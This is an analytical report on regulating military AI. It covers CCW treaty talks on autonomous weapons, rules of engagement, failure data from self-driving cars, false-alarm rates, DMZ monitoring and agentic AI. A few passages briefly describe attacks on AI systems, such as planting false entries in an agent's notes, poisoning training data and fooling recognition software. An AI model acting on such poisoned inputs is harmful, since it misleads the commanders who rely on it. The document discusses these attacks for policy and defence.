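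The group finished in September 2026 with an agreed definition and some basic principles. This was an achievement, since Bruun and colleagues had still been unsure whether the group could agree on anything by the deadline. The ICRC commended the draft in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) and thought it captured much of the substance of the discussions.

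### From a compliance-based approach to a partial ban

In a 2016 paper, Switzerland began by setting out which existing bodies of law apply to autonomous weapons. Humanitarian and human rights law govern their development and use, and international criminal law deals with individual responsibility. In *Laws for LAWS*, the disarmament campaigner Ray Acheson (2016) replied that law was only part of the problem and that a machine deciding about life and death was equally serious.

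In 2017 Switzerland submitted *A "compliance-based" approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems* and, with the Netherlands, a paper on weapons reviews, the legal checks a state makes before it adopts a new weapon. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks, lists both papers. Under a compliance-based approach, the question is whether a commander who uses a particular weapon in a particular place can still meet their legal duties, which include telling civilians from combatants, avoiding disproportionate harm to civilians and taking feasible precautions. A commander might be able to meet these duties when using a radar-hunting munition over empty sea but not over a town. In 2018 Switzerland was still sceptical about a preventive ban, according to Swissinfo.

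The government has since moved towards new rules. When the 2021 review conference failed to agree on any, the Swiss delegation regretted that some countries were misusing the consensus rule to block change, as Stern reported in *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*. In March 2022 Switzerland presented a joint submission in which a group of states accepted voluntary measures as a complement to international rules but not a replacement for them, according to the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs (2022). By May 2024 Switzerland was actively supporting negotiations on an international instrument.

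According to the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *Views of Switzerland on "lethal autonomous weapons systems"* (2024), Switzerland wants to prohibit weapons that are not reliable or predictable enough to follow the commander's intent, weapons whose effects cannot be limited as the law requires, and any others that cannot comply with international law. The department's *Conventional weapons* adds weapons whose consequences cannot be attributed to a responsible commander. Switzerland would allow the remaining systems under conditions, such as limits on where armed forces may use them and a duty to maintain human control.

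The ICRC wants to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and all autonomous weapons that directly target people. Switzerland's list overlaps with the first demand but does not include the second. An autonomous gun that targets people would therefore be illegal under the ICRC's proposal even if it could reliably tell soldiers from civilians, but it might be legal under the Swiss one if it were reliable enough.

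The approach is also somewhat circular. If a weapon cannot comply with the law, its use is already illegal, so in a working paper published by UNODA (2022), the UN's disarmament office, states describe such weapons as "de facto prohibited". A new treaty would then clarify the law more than it would add a prohibition. That could still be valuable, because engineers cannot work out from a general duty to distinguish soldiers from civilians how often a recognition program may be wrong.

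Switzerland also understands human control broadly, as something people can exercise throughout a weapon's life cycle, in design and testing as well as in targeting. On this view, a crew that sets the sector and hours in which an air defence system may fire has exercised control, even if it approves none of the shots. This approach is practical, because requiring approval for each shot would outlaw a defence that warships need. But it also lets a government claim that its engineers exercised control years before an attack, so the required degree of control needs to be spelled out.

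In 2025 Switzerland and 41 other states declared that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text. That November, Switzerland was one of five states that submitted a working paper on the group's behalf (UNODA 2025).

### A new treaty or existing law

The United States and Russia argue that existing law is enough. Humanitarian law applies to every weapon, including those invented since it was written, and it already bars attacks that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians. National weapons reviews can catch unlawful designs before armed forces buy them. Autonomy may also protect civilians if a machine aims more precisely than a frightened soldier, a possibility Switzerland also accepts. A new treaty could prohibit useful weapons if its terms were vague, and might soon be out of date if they were precise.

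The Swiss foreign ministry used part of this argument in June 2022, when it told Swissinfo that there was no legal vacuum. Laura Bruun of SIPRI disagreed in the same article, saying that humanitarian law covers all weapons but does not explicitly regulate the military use of AI, which leaves a "normative vacuum" depending on how states interpret the law. The two statements are compatible, because a rule may apply to a weapon even if governments disagree about what it requires.

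Gisel's example of a surrendering soldier illustrates the disagreement. A commander activates a weapon at noon. At 12:20 a soldier drops his rifle and raises his hands, and at 12:30 the weapon finds him. Both camps agree that the law has protected him since he surrendered. A supporter of the American view would say that the commander should not have used the weapon where surrenders were likely. A supporter of a treaty would reply that the law must forbid weapons that attack people without a human who can notice a surrender. Existing law makes it possible to condemn the attack afterwards, but it is less clear about what the commander had to do at noon, and that gap is the best legal argument for new rules.

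Supporters of new rules also point to accountability. Humanitarian law places duties on states and people, and some states think this leaves a gap when a machine makes a fatal error, as the group's chair explained in The Straits Times' *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*. The agreed principle that humans remain responsible formally narrows the gap. But a court would still have to decide whether the programmer, the operator or the commander was at fault, and each could plausibly say the error was unforeseeable.

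Gisel argues that autonomous weapons reduce people to sensor data and let an automatic process decide who lives and who dies. Better engineering would not answer this ethical objection, because it applies equally to a weapon that never hits a civilian. Anyone who accepts it has a reason to ban all autonomous weapons that target people, as the ICRC proposes.

The ICRC partly accepts the opposing legal view. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and IHL* (2025), it maintains that existing law strictly constrains these weapons and already prohibits some types, but that states need to specify the limits. There is a good case for doing so in a treaty, because years of talks have not settled what the existing law means. However, a treaty would not guarantee compliance. Several European states have recently withdrawn from the treaty banning anti-personnel mines because they feel threatened by Russia.

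foraus has an online platform for policy ideas, Policy Kitchen, where one contributor raised the same legal questions. The contributor to Policy Kitchen asks whether humanitarian law applies and whether it needs extending, and fears that someone could configure such weapons for "automated genocide", though an added note admits that this may be too dystopian. It is one user's contribution and not a position of the association.

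### The GCSP's position and its worry about armed groups

In 2024 the GCSP presented its concerns to the UN Secretary-General in a submission under its own name, rather than in a paper signed by its researchers. The Centre favoured a legally binding ban on autonomous weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law. The submission relies on a paper about the war in Ukraine by Jean-Marc Rickli, who represents the Centre in the expert group, and his colleague Federico Mantellassi. In a statement to the expert group the same year, the Centre urged it to clarify what human control requires.

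The submission's main argument is that armed forces want autonomous weapons partly because they act faster than people, so promises of human control conflict with a main reason for buying them. The GCSP therefore asks states to define the procedures and technical requirements that make control effective, and to identify the weapons that humans cannot really control. This is more demanding than the Swiss formula of control over the weapon's life cycle, because it would test whether the person in charge still understands what is happening.

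The Centre also warns that a wider range of states and non-state groups can now develop and use increasingly autonomous weapons. Most of the underlying technology has civilian as well as military uses. A group could buy a commercial drone, add image-recognition software and attach explosives. The drone would not need a radio link to an operator, so jamming would be less effective against it. Before the 2026 conference, the UN human rights office similarly warned that such weapons could become increasingly accessible to armed groups and criminals unless states prohibit them.

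A ban could keep factory-made weapons out of arsenals from which armed groups might steal or buy them, and it would give prosecutors a clear offence. It would do much less about converted drones, because the software can spread by email and the hardware is sold in shops. Concern about armed groups is therefore a stronger argument for controls on components and defences against drones than for a treaty between states.

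The GCSP preferred the expert group to the UN General Assembly as a forum. The Assembly can decide by majority, but the GCSP doubted that a parallel process there would produce a prohibition that all the major states would ratify. It expected most states to turn to the Assembly if the expert group failed to agree on a binding instrument.

### The review conference of November 2026

In October 2026, 163 states in the Assembly had already voted for a resolution calling for negotiations, five had voted against and nine, including China, had abstained, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. The United States had supported a resolution on these weapons in 2024 but opposed those of 2025 and 2026.

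The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November under the Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni. Russia immediately objected to the participation of observers, including the European Union and civil society groups, and so prevented the conference from adopting an agenda. Thöni moved the dispute into closed consultations. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations. Belgium, Brazil and Ireland had submitted the 2025 working paper together with Switzerland. Switzerland did not join the seven states' proposal, perhaps because it held the presidency and had to be acceptable to Moscow and Washington as well.

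The conference ended early on Saturday 21 November, after an all-night session. Nearly 100 states wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). Because some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", the parties agreed to "elaborate" an instrument over the next two years. The expert group is to recommend whether it should be binding.

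Reactions varied. Thöni was "particularly pleased", both as president and as Switzerland's representative, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Max Tegmark, the physicist who founded the Future of Life Institute, complained that states had decided it was enough to keep talking for a fourteenth year, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

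Thöni's satisfaction is understandable, since for several days it had been doubtful whether the conference could begin. The new mandate also goes further than the old one, because it requires the group to develop an instrument rather than just its elements. But the states that opposed a binding treaty in 2026 can do so again in 2028. The compromise also makes a move to the General Assembly less likely for now, because the expert group has not clearly failed.

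### The Geneva Process and the REAIM summits

The expert group deals only with weapons, whereas armed forces also use AI for planning, logistics and intelligence. Several governments and organisations have adopted ethical principles such as responsibility, traceability and reliability for these wider uses. The GCSP considered the principles few, vague and inconsistent, and started the Geneva Process on AI Principles to work out what they mean, how armed forces can apply them and how they relate to international law.

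According to the GCSP's *The Geneva Process on AI Principles*, the process combines research, consultations and workshops, and examines each principle from legal, technical, ethical and military perspectives. In June 2022, 19 experts from Europe, Oceania and the Americas met to connect the principles with existing law. They included academics and representatives of NATO, the EU, the ICRC and several states. In November, 25 technical experts worked through use cases to see what the principles would require in the design, development and use of a system. The following month, the GCSP and the Swiss mission to NATO presented insights from the workshops at a working breakfast there.

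The main published result is a series of articles for *Articles of War*, a blog of the Lieber Institute at the US Military Academy at West Point. The articles cover subjects including bias, legal reviews of weapons and the unexpected behaviour of complex systems. The process has produced a network of experts and published analysis, but no text that governments have adopted. The named participants are mostly Western, which suits a project on principles written by the Pentagon, NATO and the EU but makes little use of the access to Russia and China that a neutral host can offer.

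The GCSP also takes part in REAIM, a series of summits on responsible AI in the military domain that brings together governments, companies and researchers. The summits cover far more than autonomous weapons, but they do not negotiate treaties. The Netherlands and South Korea held the first in The Hague in February 2023, where the GCSP organised a panel on drone swarms. At the second, in Seoul in September 2024, it ran a workshop with the George C. Marshall Center on AI and other emerging technologies. The organisers postponed the third from September 2025 to February 2026. The UN has since taken up military AI as a whole too, with the General Assembly deciding in December 2025 to hold three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026.

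### Rules of engagement as a form of regulation

Tobias Vestner, who directs the GCSP's research and policy department, proposes regulating military AI through rules of engagement, which armed forces already have. These are instructions on when, where and how a force may use its weapons. He developed the idea in *Military Operations and Artificial Intelligence* (Vestner 2021) and restated it in the Lieber Institute's *Rules of Engagement as a Regulatory Framework for Military Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

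Vestner starts from the premise that international law applies to military AI but gives no specific guidance on it, so armed forces need rules that translate the law into practice. He argues that these rules must take political, military, legal and ethical considerations into account together. They must also be specific to each use, since a weapon needs different limits from a program that manages health care, and concrete enough to guide behaviour yet flexible enough for changing situations.

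Vestner then argues that rules of engagement meet these requirements. Legal advisers usually draft the rules, basing them on military and political objectives within the limits of the law, and can add ethical restrictions. A force can write separate rules for each mission and system, and the rules specify which commander may change them. He concludes that they are well suited to regulating military AI, particularly to defining human control.

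The rules for a radar-hunting munition might permit its use only inside a marked zone, for at most 40 minutes and against listed types of military radar. They might also require an operator to watch throughout, report anything unexpected and ask a higher headquarters before any attack near an airport. "Meaningful human control" would then be a set of instructions that the operator could follow. In the 2021 paper, Vestner suggests that engineers could program the system not to act outside some limits. This works only if the software can recognise those limits reliably enough.

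One objection is that a state's rules of engagement do not bind its enemy, are usually hidden from it and are easy to change. Vestner notes that armed forces do not generally share the full rules with all ranks. The flexibility he values also lets a government that is losing a war widen the zone, extend the 40 minutes or remove the operator without outsiders being able to tell.

His proposal for model rules, or a code of conduct for operators of targeting systems, is part of the answer. Templates already exist in NATO and in the San Remo Handbook on rules of engagement. States could publish a model for autonomous weapons while keeping the details of each mission secret. Others could then judge the standard, but they still could not verify that anyone followed it.

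Specialists examined the same question at a workshop at the Asser Institute in The Hague in November 2024. They found that rules of engagement remain fundamental but that AI also calls for thorough risk assessments, clear instructions and continuous operator training, according to the Asser Institute's *Can Rules of Engagement and military directives effectively control military AI?* (2025). Vestner had also argued in 2021 that if AI helps to manage the rules, they may become so detailed and change so quickly that staff lose track of what is permitted.

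He presents rules of engagement as a way to implement existing and future law, not as a substitute for a treaty. His case for using them that way is persuasive, because even a strict treaty would leave commanders to set the zone and the time limit. Rules of engagement are much weaker as a restraint between enemies, because a government that decides to let its weapons attack people without human approval will write rules that authorise it.

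## Reliability of AI in armed forces and intelligence services

An error in software that sorts drone footage or translates intercepted calls can contribute to an attack on the wrong people, even if the software controls no weapon. In CSS Analyses no. 251, the Center for Security Studies (2019) argued that the way armed forces integrate AI organisationally, technically and functionally determines the balance between its benefits and risks. It observed that the public debate on military AI mainly revolved around autonomous weapons instead.

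### Fitting AI into an armed force

Functional integration concerns which tasks a force gives to software. The same image-recognition program can help a quartermaster count trucks in a depot or an artillery officer find trucks to shell. A 5% error rate is a nuisance in the depot but may kill civilians when the artillery relies on the program. The international debate was slow to take up such differences. *Artificial Intelligence Beyond Weapons* (2023), a report by the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, states that UN discussions of military AI had until then taken place mainly in the expert group on autonomous weapons. UNIDIR's *AI in the Military Domain* (2025) treats command, intelligence, logistics and training as subjects in their own right.

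Technical integration means getting the software the data it needs, in a usable form, from sensors and radios that a force has bought over several decades. Less has changed here. Vasankari (2026) still describes data as the main constraint on military AI and the greatest opportunity for improving it in *War Machine Learning*, a doctoral dissertation at the University of Turku.

Organisational integration determines who receives the software's output, who checks it and who may act on it. According to The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence But Not the System Around It*, an analyst may now get machine-generated correlations in seconds but wait hours or days for other agencies to coordinate, validate the sources and approve the product. If a search takes four hours and approval takes two days, AI that makes the search instantaneous shortens the whole process by only about 8%. A commander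 who wants more speed has to shorten the checks, which is risky.

The biggest change since 2019 is that armed forces have gone from planning for AI to using it. *South Korean Military-AI Integration* (Choi, 2026) describes AI as a reality at the front in South Korea, where the army uses it for border surveillance and in its tactical command system. The Swiss Armed Forces devoted much of an issue of their journal, *stratos* (2023), to AI, including an article by Niklas Masuhr on the first lessons from Ukraine about AI as an enabling technology. In the foreword, Thomas Süssli, then chief of the armed forces, wrote that the fastest player, not the largest, would prevail in future, and that people must be able to make mistakes and learn from them. His advice about mistakes is sensible for digitalising an army's administration, but it is harder to follow with a weapon, because the first serious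 mistake may kill someone.

### What self-driving cars get wrong

Armed forces rarely publish how their AI fails, so Cummings (2026), in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons*, studied self-driving cars, which have public accident records. Mary Cummings is an engineering professor at George Mason University and was one of the US Navy's first female fighter pilots. The GCSP published her analysis, which the US Office of Naval Research partly funded.

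American regulators require companies to report crashes that happen on public roads while some form of autonomy is engaged. Cummings and a colleague sorted the 2023 reports from California into four types.

| Failure | Share of crashes | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Possible false detection | 50% | The car brakes hard for an obstacle that does not exist, and the vehicle behind runs into it |
| Unexpected action by others | 33% | A person or vehicle does something the software did not predict |
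| Missed detection | 10% | The car fails to recognise a pole, a gate or a flooded road |
| Planning mistake | 7% | The car perceives the scene correctly but chooses a bad path, for example around a cyclist |

According to Cummings, the developers had anticipated only the missed detections and planning mistakes. About five in six crashes therefore involved failures discovered only once the cars were on real roads. She suspects that shadows or a low sun cause some of the false detections, and says there is no known way to prevent them.

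Her main example of an unexpected action is an accident in San Francisco in October 2023. A human-driven car hit a woman crossing the street at night and threw her into the path of a self-driving car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car's software had predicted a collision at least seven seconds earlier, but the car sped up. It then braked hard, hit the woman and stopped with her underneath. Its accelerometers had registered the impact, but it had no sensors on its underside and kept no memory of the person its camera had just seen. It pulled over to the kerb, dragging her about six metres. A drone that loses sight of a child behind a wall could fail in the same way if its software treats anything out of view as absent.

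Cummings compares the 50% figure with human drivers, for whom only about 30% of crashes involve being hit from behind. Both figures are shares of all crashes, so the higher one does not mean that self-driving cars are hit from behind more often. If human drivers had 100 crashes over a certain distance, 30 of them from behind, and self-driving cars had 40 over the same distance, 20 of them from behind, the share would be higher for self-driving cars even though they had a third fewer such crashes. Cummings gives no crash rate per kilometre, so her data show how self-driving cars fail but not how often. She calls the false detections "possible" because she infers them from the pattern of the crashes.

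### Generative AI and the case for testing

Cummings considers generative AI, which produces text or images from patterns in its training data, even less suitable for weapons. She argues that it invents facts, reasons poorly about space and mathematics and cannot verify its own work. Much of her evidence is old. Her figure of 53% accuracy in spatial reasoning comes from a 2023 study of image generators, and several of her other sources tested GPT-4 or earlier models. The best models of 2026 are far better at mathematics, so that part of her argument no longer holds as she states it. Her concern about reliability holds up better, because a commander cannot tell from a high average score in which situations a model will fail.

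To compare risks, Cummings plots uses of AI on a chart by how much harm a failure could cause and how non-deterministic the system is, meaning how far its outputs may vary for the same input. Robot vacuum cleaners are among the harmless uses, medical transcription is in the high-risk zone and generative AI in weapons ranks worst. The chart is useful for setting priorities, but non-determinism is a poor measure of unreliability. A recognition program with no randomness that misidentifies an object in a foggy image will do so every time it processes that image. For a weapon, how well the program handles images unlike those it was trained on matters more.

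Cummings nevertheless opposes a general ban on AI in weapons, because the same methods run smart-home devices and plan the paths of airliners. This argument is weak, since a treaty can ban a use without banning the technology. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chlorine as a weapon but lets waterworks use it. Her other point, that important states have stayed out of the treaty against anti-personnel mines, is stronger. She may well accept a narrower ban, since in 2025 she presented a paper titled *Prohibiting Generative AI in Any Form of Weapon Control*.

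Cummings proposes "meaningful human certification", in which people establish beforehand what weapons can and cannot do, because the weapons move too fast for people to supervise them during an attack. She wants governments to build physical test ranges, if necessary with private money, and stop relying on simulation alone. She also wants the United Nations, NATO and interested countries to develop common test protocols, partly because the US government has cut its own testing staff. Her model is commercial aviation, where sharing accident reports helped solve problems with automation in the 1990s. Armed forces will find it difficult to share such reports, since details of how a weapon fails would also show an enemy how to defeat it.

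Physical tests are better at discovering unknown failures than at proving that failures are rare. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, testers need about 3,000 consecutive attempts without a failure. They can do that at a range with a camera but hardly with a missile, and they may have to start again after a major software update. This limits the assurance that certification can provide, but it does not weaken Cummings's case for the ranges, because nobody would have thought to simulate the Cruise accident.

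### How far the comparison with cars holds

Weapons and self-driving cars use similar image recognition, and both encounter situations that their designers did not foresee. Cummings also points out that self-driving cars still depend on remote human operators to interpret difficult scenes or take over the driving. Weapons can rely less on such help, because an enemy can jam the link to the operator and a missile in flight cannot stop and wait, as a self-driving car usually can.

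Very few people in road traffic try to deceive a car's AI. If a certain shadow makes the car brake for nothing, the error occurs whenever that shadow happens to fall on the road. An enemy, however, can cause such errors on purpose, for example with camouflage. The computer security expert Bruce Schneier expects governments' AI systems to face constant attack. In the Harvard Gazette's *Worried about how AI may affect foreign policy?* (2026), he predicts that any AI system that makes recommendations to a government "will be hacked".

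In other respects, a weapon may have an easier task. A munition searching for warships over the open sea will encounter fewer surprises than a taxi in San Francisco. Its crew can also restrict it to a small area for a few minutes, whereas a taxi company wants to serve the whole city all day. The comparison is therefore most useful for weapons used among civilians, where the variety of people and vehicles is similar and mistakes do the most harm.

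### Why most alerts can be false

Even accurate software can produce mostly false alarms when hostile objects are rare. In a hypothetical example, a sensor sees 10,000 objects a day, 10 of them hostile. Its software detects 99% of the hostile objects and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It raises about 10 correct alerts a day (10 × 0.99 = 9.9) and about 100 false ones (9,990 × 0.01 = 99.9), so only about 9% of its alerts are real (9.9 ÷ 109.8).

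A manufacturer could truthfully advertise this system as 99% accurate, but its operator gets an alert every 13 minutes, day and night, and ten out of eleven are false. At five minutes each, checking the alerts takes more than nine hours a day. After a week of some 700 false alarms, the operator may start to dismiss alerts without checking them. Dismissing every alert would be the right decision 91% of the time, but it would let through every hostile object the system had found. An operator who trusted the system and approved an attack on every alert would attack ten harmless objects for each hostile one.

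An order to "supervise" the system therefore achieves little by itself. Whatever the law requires, the operator has only nominal control without enough time to assess each alert, a second source of information such as another camera, and permission to hold fire when in doubt.

Operators can also start to rely too much on the system when it does not flag an object. Only about one in 99,000 unflagged objects is hostile, so it is reasonable for operators to stop checking them. But if the lens fogs up or an enemy finds a way to fool the software, hostile objects will go unflagged and nobody will check them.

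Reducing false alarms helps more than improving detection. If the software wrongly flagged only 0.1% of harmless objects, half of its alerts would be real. Raising detection from 99% to 100% would barely change that share. A ministry buying such a system should therefore ask how many false alarms it produces in a normal week at the place where soldiers will use it.

### Machines in the Korean demilitarised zone

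On a quiet border, hostile objects are much rarer than in this example. If only one appeared each month, the same sensor would raise about 3,000 false alerts for every real one. South Korea faces this kind of problem in the demilitarised zone (DMZ) between the two Koreas, a strip about 240 km long and 4 km wide with an estimated two million mines and unexploded munitions. Its armed forces already watch the zone with thousands of cameras, but a falling population leaves them with fewer soldiers to check the images.

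In the GCSP brief *Monitoring Demilitarised Zones in the Age of Uncrewed and AI Systems* (2026), Michael Bosack describes South Korea's plan to replace many of the soldiers in the demilitarised zone with machines. Bosack was deputy secretary of the UN Command's armistice commission and negotiated with the North Korean army. In the plan's first phase, drones, robot dogs and remotely controlled machine guns and grenade launchers supplement the soldiers. In the second, fewer soldiers remain in the zone and operators control the machines from the rear. In the third, the machines operate autonomously and people step in only when there is an incident or a problem.

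Bosack accepts that there are good reasons for such a plan. Drones can fly over mines, and fewer soldiers in the zone means fewer chances of an accidental clash. But he sees five dilemmas that the South Korean plan does not directly address:

- **Legal:** The 1953 armistice has no provisions for uncrewed systems. If one side assumes that everything the agreement does not mention is forbidden, it may treat a surveillance drone as a violation.
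- **Moral:** A system may misjudge what people are doing, and someone has to decide whether it may use force against them.
- **Technological:** Battlefield systems are made to find and destroy targets, while a monitoring mission needs restraint. Commercial products are not made for minefields.
- **Practical:** A drone that loses contact with its operator may cross the boundary. A "runaway" gun may keep firing after the operator releases the trigger.
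- **Security:** Each side may answer the other's new machines with more of its own, until both are less safe than before.

The moral dilemma is the one most closely connected with false alarms. North Korean soldiers sometimes do manual work in the zone, and on thermal cameras their axes and other tools can look like small arms. People also occasionally defect across the zone, and a recognition program may have trouble distinguishing them from infiltrators, since both move on foot where nobody should be. The program would have to learn the difference from few cases, and a mistake could start an exchange of fire or kill someone who wants to surrender.

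Bosack wants the parties to agree in writing on which systems they may use, and to tell each other what the systems are for. He would allow autonomous operation only for fixed surveillance equipment that cannot use force, and keep armed or mobile systems under direct human control. He also recommends equipment designed for monitoring, and proper training and maintenance before deployment. He warns that South Korean politicians are putting quick demonstrations of such systems ahead of training and field tests. A remotely controlled weapon failed to fire during an exchange of fire in May 2020, which did little harm, but a gun firing by itself could do far more.

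These recommendations are sound, though the written agreement would need North Korea's consent. In 2018 the two Koreas agreed on zones where neither would fly drones, but both have since abandoned that agreement, and several drone incursions have added to the mistrust. South Korea could start by telling the North about the machines in advance, which requires no consent. It could also pass the information through a third party such as Switzerland, which has helped to observe the armistice since 1953 as a member of the Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission.

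Bosack's distinction between surveillance and force is less clear in practice, because a soldier with a remotely controlled machine gun may rely on an alert from a fixed surveillance camera. If the screen labels a man with an axe as armed, the soldier still controls the gun but starts with a false belief. A rule that keeps a human in charge of the gun should therefore also require that person to look at the original, unlabeled picture before firing.

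Bosack believes his lessons also apply to a future buffer zone between Russia and Ukraine. There, drones could help verify that both armies had withdrawn, provided the two sides agreed on their use and a third party oversaw it.

### Intelligence analysis and forged evidence

Intelligence services have similar problems with reports and intercepts. Lucas Renaud's brief for the Center for Security Studies, *Intelligence Trends*, is subtitled "Tradecraft, Technology, and Public Trust". Tradecraft means the methods services use to gather and test information. AI helps analysts read more material, but it also helps adversaries forge it.

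There is some experimental evidence for the benefit. Borghoff (2024) tested a program that searches and summarises texts and picks out names. According to CISS's *New paper on the use of AI in military intelligence* (2025), a notice by the research centre in Munich that ran the experiment, two groups worked on a realistic case, one with AI and one without. Under time pressure, the group with AI produced clearly better assessments, but its members were no more confident in their analysis. That is mildly reassuring, because overconfidence would be a warning sign of over-reliance. But the result applies to one program and one exercise, and the paper also found limits when the information was ambiguous or contradictory, as much of the most important intelligence is.

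Decision-makers appear to recognise some of these limits. In a British study from 2023–24, which techUK's *Centre for Emerging Technology & Security publish report on AI* summarises, they were more willing to trust AI to identify events than to explain what caused them. A satellite picture can confirm that tanks have moved, but it is much harder to check why they moved. Decision-makers also trusted results more when sources that did not use AI confirmed them. But the researchers warned that services that refuse to use AI risk missing important patterns.

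As with nuclear early warning, confirmation helps only if the sources are independent. A summary may list three documents as confirming a troop movement when all three rely on one forged video. Schneier says that Russian attackers already manipulate AI training data, so the forgery may even have influenced the program used to assess it. *Studies in Intelligence*, the CIA's journal, published an argument that such fabrication makes human sources more valuable. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026) emphasises that the officers who run these sources can test their reliability over time and use them to check technical intelligence. The CIA has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the reasoning is plausible, because forging a hundred documents is much easier than keeping a human agent's cover story consistent for ten years.

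These checks take time, and Sherman Kent, a founder of American intelligence analysis, pointed out that analysis is useless if it arrives too late. The Cipher Brief's *Case for Analytic Tradecraft Reform* recalls his view in arguing for more attention to what decision-makers need. A service could list the missing checks on each quick assessment. A minister could then act on the assessment in an emergency and otherwise wait for confirmation.

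### Leaders who can overrule the machine

Ministers and generals also need to be able to doubt a result. In the GCSP's *Are Peace and Security Leaders Ready for AI?* (2026), staff members Ines Gassal-Bosch and Peter Cunningham warn of "cognitive off-loading", in which people hand so much mental work to machines that their own critical thinking declines. Errors may then go unnoticed, and leaders may lose the confidence to challenge a machine. They cite UNIDIR's warning that if a system loses power or comes under attack, operations may collapse because staff no longer know how to do the work themselves.

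Gassal-Bosch and Cunningham recommend four strengths: independent thinking, human connection, foresight and a culture of learning. Leaders should decide where to use AI and where to limit it, and their organisations should routinely question its recommendations. In peace talks, for example, software may miss the hints in a diplomatic text, so leaders should interpret its summaries using their own knowledge of the people and the culture.

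They also warn of "shadow AI", the use of tools that an organisation has not approved. A diplomat who pastes a confidential note into an online translator may disclose it to the provider, which could combine many such queries to work out what a government is planning. Yet they also want staff at all levels to experiment with AI. Both aims are reasonable, but an organisation can pursue them together only if it offers approved tools that staff prefer to unapproved ones.

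The advice to question machines is right but too general to help the operator in the false-alarm example, who cannot investigate every alert at length. Airport security has a more practical method. Screening machines occasionally insert the image of a weapon into the picture of a harmless bag, and supervisors record whether the screener notices it. An army could similarly insert known test cases among real alerts, as long as no weapon could fire on them, and measure how often its operators wrongly follow the software. It could also switch the software off for one shift a month to check whether they can still do the work without it.

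## AI agents and the risk of escalation

The software in the false-alarm example raises an alert and waits for an operator. An AI agent would continue on its own. It might send a drone for a closer look, search another database or block a suspicious connection, and report afterwards. Rickli and Knappe examine such systems in Geneva Paper 37/26, which the GCSP published on 23 April 2026 with its usual disclaimer. They write for people who may soon have to make decisions about agents. Rickli sits on the digitalisation advisory board of the chief of the Swiss Armed Forces, and Jack Shanahan, a retired general who directed the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, commented on a draft of the paper.

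### What makes a system agentic

Agentic AI means AI systems that plan and carry out multi-step tasks towards a goal with little human supervision. Rickli and Knappe note that no definition is universally accepted, and they present agentic AI as the third wave of recent development, after predictive and generative AI. Predictive AI, which began to spread about 15 years ago, uses patterns learned from data to classify or forecast, for example to recognise a tank in a photograph. Generative AI, which reached a mass public around 2023, produces text or images at a user's request. An AI agent planning a convoy can look up road closures, order fuel and change the route when a bridge closes, without a new request at each step.

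The waves overlap, because most of today's agents use a large language model, the kind of model behind chatbots, to interpret instructions and make plans. The division into waves also simplifies the history. The paper credits the first wave with introducing neural networks, which researchers had already built in the 1950s. It acknowledges that planning programs such as STRIPS and Soar pursued goals decades ago. The new element is that one agent can now handle many kinds of task without a programmer preparing it for each.

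The paper distinguishes autonomy, the power to act and decide independently, from agency, the degree to which a system can adapt to reach goals in complex environments with limited supervision. Agency increases with the complexity of the environment, the complexity of the goal, independence in carrying out the task, and adaptability. An anti-personnel mine is autonomous but has almost no agency, since it has one response to one stimulus. AlphaGo, the program that beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016, excelled in an environment that never changed, so the paper calls it a narrow agent.

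This distinction is useful for arms control, because a definition of autonomous weapons based only on human intervention puts a mine and a highly adaptable drone in the same class. But agency is a matter of degree and the paper sets no threshold, so the term is easy to abuse. The paper cites a 2025 report that only about 130 of the thousands of companies claiming to sell agentic AI had a real product.

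An agent has four components. Suppose a brigade uses an agent to keep its vehicles fuelled. The perception module gathers fuel readings, weather reports and messages from drivers. The cognitive module, which contains the language model, breaks the goal into smaller tasks and chooses a plan. The action module carries out the plan with tools, such as one that sends orders to a depot. The learning module uses the results to improve the next plan. In practice, most agents built on language models learn only a little during use. The underlying model stays the same, and the agent keeps notes that it rereads later.

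An enemy can attack an agent through any of its components. False fuel readings would mislead the perception module for as long as they lasted, while a false entry in the agent's notes could distort every later plan.

Rickli and Knappe describe current agents as "human-agency AI" because people set the broad goals that determine what the agents do. In "machine-agency AI", the goals would arise inside the system. They compare an AI agent to an estate agent, who decides how to sell a house but not whether to sell it. The brigade's agent likewise chooses the depot, but a human decided that the vehicles need fuel. They also say that people determine the environments in which agents work, a claim that is now less accurate than the one about goals.

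### Military uses and their timing

According to Rickli and Knappe, agents can serve armed forces in three ways. As analytical enablers they help staff understand a situation and plan, as force multipliers they increase what a given number of soldiers can do, and as disruptors they change how wars are fought. The authors estimate when each use might arrive:

| Role | Demonstrated since 2024 | Plausible in one to three years | Speculative, more than three years away |
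|---|---|---|---|
| Analytical enabler | Some capabilities in controlled experiments | Better situational awareness, decision support, wargames and proposed courses of action | None listed |
| Force multiplier | Partially autonomous cyber attacks | Military software written by agents; fully autonomous cyber attacks | Agentic weapons that run whole missions; defensive agents for physical deterrence; closer teamwork with soldiers in combat |
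| Disruptor | Malware that adapts its tactics to a limited extent | Autonomous influence operations | Fully agentic malware; decentralised swarms; biological risks |

One of their examples of analysis comes from the American war against Iran. The US military reportedly used Maven Smart System, a program by the company Palantir that includes Anthropic's model Claude, to propose and rank targets. The military struck around a thousand targets in the first 24 hours. The example concerns decision support more than agents, since the software proposed targets and people ordered the attacks. But it helps explain why armed forces also want agents to speed up the planning that follows. In a project called Thunderforge, the Pentagon's innovation unit has commissioned agents that simulate scenarios and refine proposed plans.

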